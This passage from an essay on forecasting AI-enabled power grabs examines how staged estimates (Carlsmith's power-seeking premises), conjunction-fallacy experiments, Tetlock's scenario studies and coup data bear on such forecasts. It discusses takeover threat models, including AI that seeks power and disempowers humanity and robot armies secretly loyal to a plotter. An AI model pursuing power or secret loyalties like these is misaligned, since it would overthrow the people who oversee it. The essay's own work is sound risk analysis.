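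He still recommended the method. Businesses routinely predict how many website visitors will become customers by estimating the share that will pass each step, and Kaufman says this works far better than guessing the final figure. He also thinks that going through the steps protects people from the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or how much can go wrong. Another commenter, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters reasoned in stages all the time. But nobody has been able to check and correct forecasts of coups that use superhuman AI, whereas a business can watch thousands of visitors pass through each step and adjust its figures, and the tournament's forecasters mostly answered questions that events soon settled.

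Several commenters rightly objected to the word "fallacy", which could mean either that splitting an outcome into stages is itself an error or only that people who do it often go wrong. The first meaning lets a critic dismiss an estimate just for having many stages. But the chain rule is a theorem, so a low staged estimate can be wrong only if a figure in it is wrong or the outcome doesn't need all the stages, and a critic should be able to say which.

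A later exchange shows how difficult this can be in practice. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five figures to get a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI: 90% that superintelligent agents are built, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that they can defeat humanity. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had conditioned each figure on the previous ones. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that telling oneself "this is conditional" doesn't make it so. Harms pointed to a passage in which the blogger took an "outside view" of each step, falling back on general uncertainty. Someone who imagines that three particular failures have happened should learn something from them about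 the fourth step, and falling back on general uncertainty ignores that information.

Harms also noticed that the five stages leave out the danger of people misusing an AI that obeys them. Bentham's Bulldog separately put that danger at 8%. His staged figure was therefore a fair answer to a narrow question, but it made up less than half of his own estimate of the total danger from superintelligent AI.

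### Carlsmith's six premises

The most carefully documented staged estimate in this field also concerns AI takeover. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070 and multiplied his probabilities for them to get about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%. The original figures are out of date but still useful, because he explained his method fully and other people answered the same questions.

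Carlsmith listed the main objections to his own method. People may fail to imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may also be reluctant to assign very high probabilities. And catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false, which would make the product of the probabilities only a lower bound. He thought that adding a percentage point or two would cover power-seeking scenarios that didn't fit his premises, and he excluded cases in which AI gives people the wrong kind of power. He also warned against using too few premises, because an argument with only one or two can hide how many assumptions it depends on.

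When he tried low and high figures for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought Carlsmith's 5% far too low and partly blamed the format. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will drift towards 50% for each, and so towards 1 in 2ⁿ overall. That is 1 in 64 (1.6%) for six premises and 1 in 8 (12.5%) for three. Carlsmith had also given a version with three premises, and his 5% lay between these two figures. Soares worried that the estimate reflected the format more than it reflected anything about AI.

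He also argued that the premises share hidden causes. If the world passes the first few stages on someone's list, some underlying cause is probably driving events, and the later stages should then look much more likely. Carlsmith accepted part of this. He was already considering a higher probability for his fifth premise, because a world in which rogue AI has done a trillion dollars of damage may well be one in which it can go on to defeat everyone. But he saw no reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when advanced AI arrives. He thought the forecaster's reliability might be a more important link. If the first three stages happen as a pessimist predicted, we should trust the pessimist more about the fourth. Likewise, a reader who saw governments merge their AI projects and then hand one person control of them, as in the story of Reeves, would have reason to take the rest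 of that power-grab scenario more seriously.

Carlsmith would say that long lists of steps are sometimes accurate. Being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery, really does require several unlikely things. He thinks an argument has a true structure, which a good breakdown reveals. If the premises share a cause, the analyst should make that cause a premise and estimate it directly. In Silver's case, that cause might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner. In the Reeves example, it would be that his project is far ahead, and anyone who estimated that first would have avoided the error.

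In 2023 Carlsmith's employer paid for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to assess the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers. The table compares them with Carlsmith's own figures and those of Soares. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it.

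| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can plan, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
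| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **Product of the six** | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |
| **Same question in fewer parts** | 5% (three premises) | 77% (three premises) | 1% (one question) |

Soares got a lower probability from six premises than from three, though he was on guard against this. The superforecasters' medians for the individual premises multiply to a fifth of the figure they gave for all the premises together. Carlsmith's two answers agree, but he had tried to make them consistent.

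The superforecasters' gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the product of a group's median estimates can differ from the median of its members' products, even when each member is consistent. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 20% and 90%, another gives them 90% and 20%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But the forecasters' individual products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. Some of the fivefold gap could have arisen this way without anyone committing a fallacy.

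The columns differ from one another far more than the last two rows do. The fourth and fifth premises account for most of the gap between Soares and the superforecasters, who disagree about whether people would stop a dangerous AI in time. Changing the number of premises wouldn't bring them close to agreement.

### Combining the routes

Soares suggested turning the argument around and listing what humanity needs to survive. In his example, it needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of getting all three is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that survival might not need all of them, the same objection that defenders of the scenarios make to long lists of steps. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which catastrophe requires several conditions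 to hold together, with Soares's, in which any one of several conditions could cause it.

The arithmetic for routes starts from the chance that they all fail. If each of *n* routes has a chance *p* of succeeding, each fails with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the routes are independent, they all fail with a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If twenty independent routes each have a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. At 5% each, it is 64%. Someone who feels it would be arrogant to give any route less than 5% can therefore make almost anything look probable by listing more routes. This is the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. People seldom write out the calculation; more often they say that there are many ways for something to happen and leave the listener to assume that the combined chance must be large.

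Harms gives an example that runs against his own side's conclusions. To survive the next hundred years, humanity must survive each of them. Suppose somebody considers a distant year such as 2093, knows nothing special about it, and gives survival a modest-sounding 99%. Applying that figure to every year gives a 37% chance of surviving all hundred, and so a 63% chance of doom. Harms uses the example to ridicule vague figures for single stages. It also shows that a list of ways to fail is also a list of steps needed to succeed, so giving each stage a middling number can frighten people as easily as reassure them.

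### Routes that depend on the same thing

The formula above assumes that the routes are independent, and the routes to an AI power grab clearly aren't. Most of the routes Forethought describes need AI that can replace a ruler's human supporters. If such AI never arrives, the hacked army, the secretly loyal robots and the private force all fail. When every route shares a prerequisite, the probability that at least one succeeds can't exceed the probability of that prerequisite.

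Suppose the shared prerequisite has a probability of 30%, and there are 20 routes that all require it. If the prerequisite holds, each route has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds, given the prerequisite, is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Multiplying by 30% gives an overall probability of about 26%.

Each route has an overall probability of 30% × 10%, or 3%. Someone who overlooked the prerequisite might wrongly treat the 20 routes as independent, which gives 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. They might instead make the mistake of adding the probabilities, which gives 60%. Addition is correct only if no two routes could both succeed. That can't be the case here, because 20 mutually exclusive routes at 10% each would add up to 200% once the prerequisite held.

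Adding routes makes the errors larger. With 40 routes, the correct total rises from 26% to just under 30%, and it can never exceed 30%. The figure calculated by treating the routes as independent rises to 70%, and the simple sum rises to 120%.

Defenders are right that refuting individual routes achieves little. In the example, showing that ten of the 20 routes were impossible would lower the total only from 26% to about 20%. But a critic could cut the total to 2.6% without discussing any of the routes, by showing that the prerequisite had a probability of 3% and not 30%. Gunitsky's argument that AI will go on needing human keepers is so important because, if it is right, it weakens nearly every route at once.

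Some routes share a condition that the others don't need. For example, the shortage of military robots that Steckler describes mainly hinders coups by force. Suppose that 15 of the 20 routes also need an automated army, which has a 50% chance of existing if the main prerequisite holds. Suppose too that each of the 15 has a 20% chance once the army exists, which keeps its overall chance at 3%. The total falls from 26% to 21%, although no single route has become less likely. The same question of how much the routes have in common applies to the estimates that Forethought published for separate routes in November 2026.

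A common cause makes it more likely that every step in a scenario happens, but less likely that at least one of several routes succeeds. In the Reeves example, three events each had a 50% chance and shared a common cause. When the plot needed all three, the common cause raised the probability from 12.5% to 36.5%. If any one of them had been enough, it would have lowered the probability from 87.5% to 63.5%. Ignoring common causes will therefore usually lead critics to underestimate a scenario's probability and defenders to overestimate the danger.

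### Consistent figures and true ones

Arithmetic can show that a person's beliefs are inconsistent. Kaufman gives the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of war, a 50% chance of war with Russia and a 50% chance of war with China. Unless the two wars could only happen together, the first figure is too low or at least one of the others is too high. Likewise, a reader who puts the chance of any AI power grab at 1%, but whose figures for the steps of a single scenario multiply to 5%, has to change at least one figure. So does a reader who puts it at 40% but sees only a 30% chance of AI able to replace soldiers and officials, if every route they have in mind requires such AI. In both cases, the arithmetic doesn't show which figure to change.

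Checking the arithmetic also can't show which of two consistent estimates is right. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) cites a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%, 250 times lower. A gap that large can arise without either side multiplying wrongly. If the catastrophe took six steps, one person could reach 25% by giving each step a chance of about 79%, and another could reach 0.1% by giving each about 32%. They would disagree by a factor of about two and a half at every step.

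Lohn argues that a single probability doesn't show how much of it comes from ignorance. If you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 3. But the one star you have seen supports a chance of only 1 in 6, and the chance could be as high as 4 in 6 if all three unseen sides have stars. Lohn proposes that experts say how strong their evidence is for a catastrophe, how strong it is against one, and how much they don't know. An expert who says 25% might have weighed solid evidence on both sides, or might have almost no evidence and think the little there is favours safety by three to one.

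The figures for AI power grabs are mostly of the latter kind. Nobody has observed an AI-controlled army, so nobody has been able to count how often commanders misuse one. Splitting the danger into steps and routes can replace one unanswerable question with smaller ones. There is evidence on some of these, such as how often conspirators betray one another or how quickly armies adopt new weapons. For the others, a forecaster has to rely on judgment, and a detailed story may influence that judgment before the forecaster multiplies any numbers.

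## Experiments on how detailed stories affect judgment

Adding a detail to a forecast can make it seem more likely, even to people who forecast for a living. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

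The second figure should be no higher than the first, because any future that contains both events also contains a suspension of relations. Instead it was more than three times as high. The forecasters made a smaller error of the same kind about oil. One group put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, while another put the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. (The averages are geometric means. These suit answers on a scale that runs from less than 0.01% to 50% or more, because a few large answers don't swamp the rest.)

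That April, Tversky and Kahneman had given similar problems to 245 students in Canada. Some estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that caused a flood with the same death toll, and their average answer was 3.1%.

People make the same mistake when they can see both descriptions. In the best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. 85% of them said she was more likely to be a "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than a "bank teller". Expertise in a subject gave little protection. When doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, they placed an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above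 the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of direct comparisons. Training in statistics helped more. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake about Linda when they rated both statements. Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make them elsewhere.

### Causes and motives

Tversky and Kahneman think that when people are asked about a probability, they assess something easier, and this assessment then affects their answer. People assess how well Linda fits a stereotype, and how strongly an invasion of Poland would lead to a diplomatic break. An invasion could easily have led to a break, so the probability of a break *given* an invasion was fairly high. People use that probability as an anchor, meaning that they start from it when they estimate the probability of both events and don't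 adjust far enough.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the link between two details matters by asking about Mr F., whom a health survey had picked at random. Of 115 students, 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. Another version paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, Mr G. The error rate fell to 29% because age could no longer help explain the heart attack.

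A reader of Forethought's story about Reeves may well think that a man whose AI runs the army's drones, tanks and communications could seize the White House. Suppose this last step has an 80% chance if all the earlier steps happen, and the earlier steps together have a 5% chance. The whole story then has a 4% chance, but a reader who starts from the 80% could easily end up with an estimate well above 4%.

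Adding a motive has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive businessman who had a conviction for smuggling and was under police investigation. They asked 171 students to rank how likely the police were to reach various conclusions about him. For half of the students, one conclusion was that he had killed an employee. For the others, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than the man being a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second. But the version with the motive can't be more likely, because it excludes killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence.

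From several problems of this kind, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act if it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and isn't the first thing that comes to mind. The motives in the power-grab stories fit this description. Kastner's CEO fears that the government will push him aside, and Reeves fears what Pentagon officials would do with his technology. Both motives are more interesting than a simple wish to rule and make the plotters more believable. They are also illustrative details, since either man could have acted for another reason.

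Tversky and Kahneman applied their results to scenarios. They accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and help set bounds on a probability, but they thought that relying mainly on scenarios to assess probabilities could be "highly misleading". A lawyer who guesses at a motive may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although each guess can only lower the account's probability. A political analyst can improve a scenario in the same way, by adding plausible causes and typical consequences.

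### The burden of each detail

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) applies this warning to futurists, who may tell detailed stories that are far more plausible than probable. He asks how the forecasters in Istanbul could have avoided the error when each saw only one version of the question. He recommends that people be alarmed by the word "and" and cut their estimate substantially, in this case by a factor of at least four. He also suggests thinking of other reasons the two countries might break off relations, since the simpler statement covers a break for any reason.

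Yudkowsky measures improbability in bits to make people feel how each added detail lowers a story's probability. Each bit halves the probability, so an event with a 1 in 2 chance has one bit of improbability and an event with a 1 in 16 chance has four. If the events are independent, both together have five bits, which is a probability of 1 in 32. People who average their impressions of the two events, instead of adding the bits, let the plausible detail make up for the implausible one. Yudkowsky recommends questioning each detail separately. If a futurist describes a nanotechnological war that begins when China rejects an arms-control agreement, the listener should ask how the futurist knows that it will be China.

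A commenter called Richard defended such stories much as 80,000 Hours defends its story of Apex AI. He said most of them are meant to convey only that *something like this* will happen, as *Frankenstein* is about reckless experiments. But he added that some people will mistake the fictional details for the claim itself. Kastner gives alternatives in the footnotes, which help people who read them avoid this mistake.

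Yudkowsky also named the multiple-stage fallacy, so he has warned against errors in both directions. The same person could make both, finding a power grab likely while reading a vivid account of one, then almost impossible after listing the stages and giving each a middling probability.

### Which group was wrong?

The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned something from the question. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, Nick Tarleton, imagined a case in which an invasion was the only likely cause of a diplomatic break, nobody would have thought of it unprompted, and everyone would have found it quite likely once it was mentioned. Those forecasters would then be right to give a higher figure, and the others' mistake would be failing to think of an invasion.

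If, for example, an invasion had a 1% chance and would have led to a break half the time, the probability of both was 0.5%. The forecasters who gave 0.47% for both would then have been about right, and those who gave 0.14% for a break of any kind would have been much too low. The experiment shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for this when they wrote that people overestimate events that fit their mental picture, underestimate events that don't, or do both.

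Scenario writers can use this point in their defence. Someone who has never heard of secret loyalty learns from Forethought's story that a plotter might use it, and may reasonably raise their estimate of how likely AI power grabs are in general. They still can't reasonably think the story of Reeves is more likely than an AI power grab of any kind.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised a different objection, that the conjunction fallacy largely disappears when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. When asked how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers active in the feminist movement, few people give the second group a larger number. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* sets out this objection and the replies to it.

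Tversky and Kahneman had reported such an effect themselves in 1983. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% mistakenly gave a higher answer to the second question. The error rate was 31% among students who first estimated the percentage of men over 55, 25% among students who thought about 100 men and estimated numbers instead of percentages, and 11% among students who did both.

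The two sides disagreed more about what happens when people see only one of the descriptions. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky reported a new version of the Linda problem, which described 1,000 women who fitted her description. Of the students who estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, 64% gave a number for feminist bank tellers that was no higher than their number for bank tellers. But when separate groups estimated the two numbers, the estimates for feminist bank tellers were significantly higher. Gigerenzer answered that no individual had been inconsistent. Kahneman and Tversky compared this objection to rejecting the results of a drug trial because no patient had taken both drugs.

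Collins sides with Kahneman and Tversky on this, and their version of the test is closer to how people encounter a power-grab scenario, because a reader usually sees one story and never has to compare it with the general event. Counting cases would help mainly if the reader made that comparison. Imagining 100 futures is also harder than imagining 100 women, although a reader might manage a narrower question, such as how many of 100 armies with robot soldiers would obey an illegal order.

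Gigerenzer also argued that probability theory doesn't apply to single events, so the usual answer about Linda couldn't violate it. This argument doesn't help critics of the scenarios, because if it is right, nobody can call an AI power grab improbable.

### Experts who imagined too many futures

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters wrote the stories. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about twenty years scoring political experts' forecasts, had experts imagine the futures themselves. Consultants recommend such exercises to reduce overconfidence, because people who picture several possible futures should become less attached to one. Tetlock tested this idea with scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy, and reported the results in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

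According to a 2006 post on Econlib, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had considered increasingly specific possibilities, such as Quebec seceding and the Maritime provinces then staying close to Ontario while Alberta considers closer ties to the United States. They found each scenario vivid enough to give it a substantial probability, but didn't lower their probabilities for the other outcomes enough to compensate.

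Tetlock borrowed a distinction between hedgehogs, who explain the world through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were the better forecasters in most of his research, but they did worse in this exercise, and the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst. LeCompte, reviewing *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios without change, and grew with the amount of detail. When Tetlock confronted the experts with their totals, hedgehogs tended to return to their original figures, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had given during the exercise.

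The exercise also seems to have made forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. LeCompte describes the evidence for this as limited, and it comes from a small number of topics. The fact that Canada stayed together also doesn't prove that everyone who thought a break-up fairly likely was wrong. The totals are stronger evidence of error, because probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes can't all be right if they add up to 158%, regardless of what happens to Canada.

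If the result carries over to AI, the people most likely to give inflated probabilities are specialists who keep an open mind about strange possibilities, as many people who write and read these scenarios do. Suppose one of them gives an AI power grab a 30% probability, as part of a set of mutually exclusive outcomes that add up to 158%. Dividing every figure by 1.58 brings the total down to 100% and the power grab down to 19%. Even 19% may be too high, because this correction shrinks all the figures in the same proportion, while Tetlock found that experts inflated scenarios of change more than the others.

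Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts on world politics were more likely to reject claims that events had nearly turned out differently if they were committed to a general theory and liked firm explanations. Similarly, a settled theory of why coups fail may keep a critic from inflating the probabilities of alternative outcomes, but it may also lead him to dismiss real possibilities.

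### What people leave out

Other experiments give defenders of the scenarios some support. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets. One was to draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another was to draw red seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or 48%. People also preferred the even bet to betting on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag with only 10% red marbles, although the chance of that was 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

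People thus seem to overestimate the chance that a series of likely steps will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will. The second tendency supports the defenders' complaint that critics underestimate the combined probability of many unlikely routes. But a single plot works only if every step succeeds, and it can fail in many unlikely ways. Tversky and Kahneman made this point when they warned that scenarios favour the success of a plan over its failure. The same bias could therefore lead people to overestimate the chance that Reeves succeeds and underestimate the chance that anyone seizes power with AI.

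In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied whether people notice what is missing from a fault tree, a diagram that lists the possible causes of a failure. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with branches for causes such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a final branch for all other problems. People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of failures to the final branch. Others saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. To be consistent with the first group, they should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing.

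In the same way, someone who reads a list of routes to an AI power grab may pay too little attention to unlisted routes. Defenders could reasonably say that this makes the danger look smaller than it is. But readers may be just as slow to notice missing obstacles. A reader who doesn't notice that Kastner's story leaves out the courts and the next election will overestimate how easily the CEO could take power.

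*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a general explanation of why lists have this effect. In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Listing the specific ways an event could happen, called "unpacking" it, tends to make it seem more likely. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". Unpacking the alternative makes the original event seem less likely.

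The theory gives each description a degree of support, written *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Suppose a reader gives "an AI power grab" a support of 1 and "no AI power grab" a support of 9. The reader will put the probability of a power grab at 10%. Now suppose a report unpacks the power grab into three routes, each with a support of 0.8. The total support for a power grab rises to 2.4 and the judged probability to 21%. Suppose a critic then unpacks "no AI power grab" into stalled technology, successful safeguards, loyal officers and so on, which doubles its support to 18. The judged probability falls back to 12%, though the reader may have learned nothing new about the world from either the report or the critic.

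Tversky and Koehler ran an experiment to rule out the possibility that people take a long list as a hint that the event is likely. They asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of that person's telephone number, which was plainly no hint. The average estimates for none, one, two and three children alone still added up to 145%.

But unpacking doesn't always raise probability estimates. Wisniewski and colleagues found that it lowered them when the list named untypical examples. People seem to interpret a category through its typical members, so an odd example may draw their attention away from the likelier ones. A list that begins with hacked robot armies might therefore make an AI power grab seem less likely to someone who would otherwise have pictured an elected leader removing the checks on his power. Qureshi remarks that such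 stories begin to feel like science fiction once someone spells out the details, which suggests that some readers do react this way.

### Training people to use scenarios

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which tested whether a short lesson could make people better at using scenarios. The project was one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, in which volunteers forecast 199 political events.

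In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, they also learned to explore their assumptions and think about best and worst cases. But the course also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, both errors that Tetlock's experts had made. Probability training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

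The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 (0.1² + 0.1²) if the event happens and 1.62 (0.9² + 0.9²) if it doesn't. The table shows average first-year scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, last week |
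|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Overall, scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat both. The gain from scenario training was modest, and by the last week it had disappeared among people who worked in teams. The project dropped scenario training in the second year and kept probability training.

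This result is compatible with Tetlock's earlier one. His experts imagined futures without such a course, while the volunteers were taught both to imagine futures and to keep their probabilities consistent. The volunteers' questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average, and the volunteers could update their forecasts as news came in. Readers of *AI 2027* or Forethought's report don't get such regular corrections. Still, the tournament is a reason to think that people can use scenarios without becoming worse forecasters, if they also learn to check their probabilities for consistency.

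In an experiment on business decisions, Phadnis (2014) found that using several scenarios didn't change experts' overall confidence in their judgment of long-range investments. Experts favoured an investment more when it proved useful in the scenario they were considering, and less when it didn't. The experiment tested judgments about an investment's usefulness, not an event's probability, but the result suggests that a scenario's outcome matters as well as its detail. This may be relevant to the power-grab stories, nearly all of which end with the plotter in charge.

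### A test for power-grab scenarios

None of these experiments used a story about AI, but they give good reason to suspect that a detailed power-grab scenario will seem more probable than it is, both to its readers and to the person who wrote it. They don't show that the events in it are improbable, so a critic who explains why people find the story convincing still has to show that some step is unlikely. Defenders who point to neglected routes to a power grab also need evidence that those routes are feasible.

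Researchers could measure the effect directly by randomly dividing people into groups and asking each person for one probability. The general event might be that, before 2036, one person or a small group uses advanced AI to take control of a national government without legitimate authority. Kastner's scenario, updated to start later, would supply the details.

| Group | What they read | What they estimate |
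|---|---|---|
| A | Only the definition of the general event | The general event |
| B | A short summary of the plot | That plot |
| C | The full story | The general event |
| D | An essay with the same facts and arguments but no plot | The general event |
| E | An equally detailed story in which the plotter fails | The general event |

A higher estimate from group B than from group A would repeat the Istanbul result. Comparing groups C and D would be more informative, because both would learn about secret loyalties and the other mechanisms. If C's estimates were higher than D's, the storytelling itself would be responsible, and Tarleton's point about new information couldn't explain the difference. Comparing C with E would show how much the ending affects the estimates.

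The researchers should include specialists in the subject, since Tetlock found that specialists were more susceptible than others. They should also ask some participants for the probabilities of several mutually exclusive outcomes, to see whether the total exceeds 100%. They could test the effect on writers by having another group give estimates before and after writing their own scenarios.

If readers of the story in such a test put the probability of a power grab at 12% on average and readers of the essay put it at 6%, anyone who had just finished the story would know roughly how much to lower their own estimate. If both groups averaged 6%, critics would have to argue about the mechanisms instead of blaming the storytelling. Neither result would reveal the true probability.

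## The historical record of plotters and of surprises

Critics of power-grab scenarios say the plotters would have to be unusually capable and united. Defenders answer that small groups have often seized power when nobody expected it. Both are claims about the past, so they can be tested against the record of real plots.

### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, listed coup attempts worldwide. They define an attempt as an open and illegal effort by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove its chief executive, and they call it a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, and 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Africa and the Americas had 314 of the attempts. Europe had 12, of which four succeeded.

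Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and have become rarer, but they haven't stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) counts more than 490 since 1950, which averages to roughly a 4% chance of an attempt per country per year. Since 2020, soldiers have taken power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). The totals may change, since Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that they would soon revise their data substantially.

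A success rate of one in two suggests that plotters don't need to be exceptional, but it covers only plots that led to an open attempt. Powell and Thyne left out rumours and plots that were never attempted, because news organisations often miss them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot that nobody had tried to carry out. If one real plot collapses in secret for every open attempt, only 25% of plots succeed, and if nine collapse, only 5% do. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois also records thwarted conspiracies, but it can't include plots that nobody discovered.

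The definition also covers only some AI plotters. Forethought's Dr Reeves would count, since he runs a government project. A president who dismantles the checks on his own office would not, because Powell and Thyne exclude seizures of power by a sitting chief executive, and removed 52 such events from their list of candidates. The head of a private company wouldn't count either, since he doesn't belong to the state. These figures therefore give no base rate (past frequency) for two of the plotters who worry Forethought most.

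Powell and Thyne also don't separate democracies from other states. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson describes coups as very rare in robust democracies, but an exact rate depends on which countries qualify. Suppose someone picks 25 established democracies and finds no successful coup in any of them over the same 61 years, or 1,525 country-years. The small-sample formula from the argument about Trump's nomination, (wins + 1) / (attempts + 2), then gives each country about a 0.07% chance of a successful coup per year, or 0.7% per decade. But Chile had four decades of constitutional government before its army overthrew Salvador Allende in 1973, and adding it to the list roughly doubles the estimate.

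### Winning by seeming to have won

In a coup, a few battalions sometimes defeat the rest of an army, which would hardly ever happen if strength alone decided the outcome. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why it happens in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws heavily on coup attempts in Ghana. As Davidson summarises the book for AXRP, soldiers don't want to fight one another and want to be on the winning side. Each officer's choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to do.

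An officer may hate the government and still obey it because he expects his colleagues to arrest him if he rebels. His colleagues may hate it too, and obey for the same reason. If everyone comes to believe the plotters will win, the same officers will obey the plotters instead. Suppose the punishment is the same for joining a coup that fails as for resisting one that succeeds. An officer who cares only about avoiding punishment will join once he thinks the coup is more than 50% likely to succeed, whichever side he prefers.

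Coup plotters' main task is to make their victory look certain. They seize a radio station and announce, without exaggerating beyond belief, that the senior generals support them. They occupy important buildings to make the claim more credible, and the lack of visible resistance then seems to confirm it. They may also assemble the top commanders, tell them that everyone present has already agreed to the coup, and wait for objections. If a commander keeps quiet because he is unsure of the others, his silence makes them less sure that he would resist. Davidson thinks a plotter with a tenth of the army could win this way, even against a majority who would have stopped him if they had known they were a majority.

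On this account, plotters can succeed without a large, united following as long as everyone else hesitates. Davidson applies the idea to a robot army, arguing that 10% of the robots could be enough if they were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

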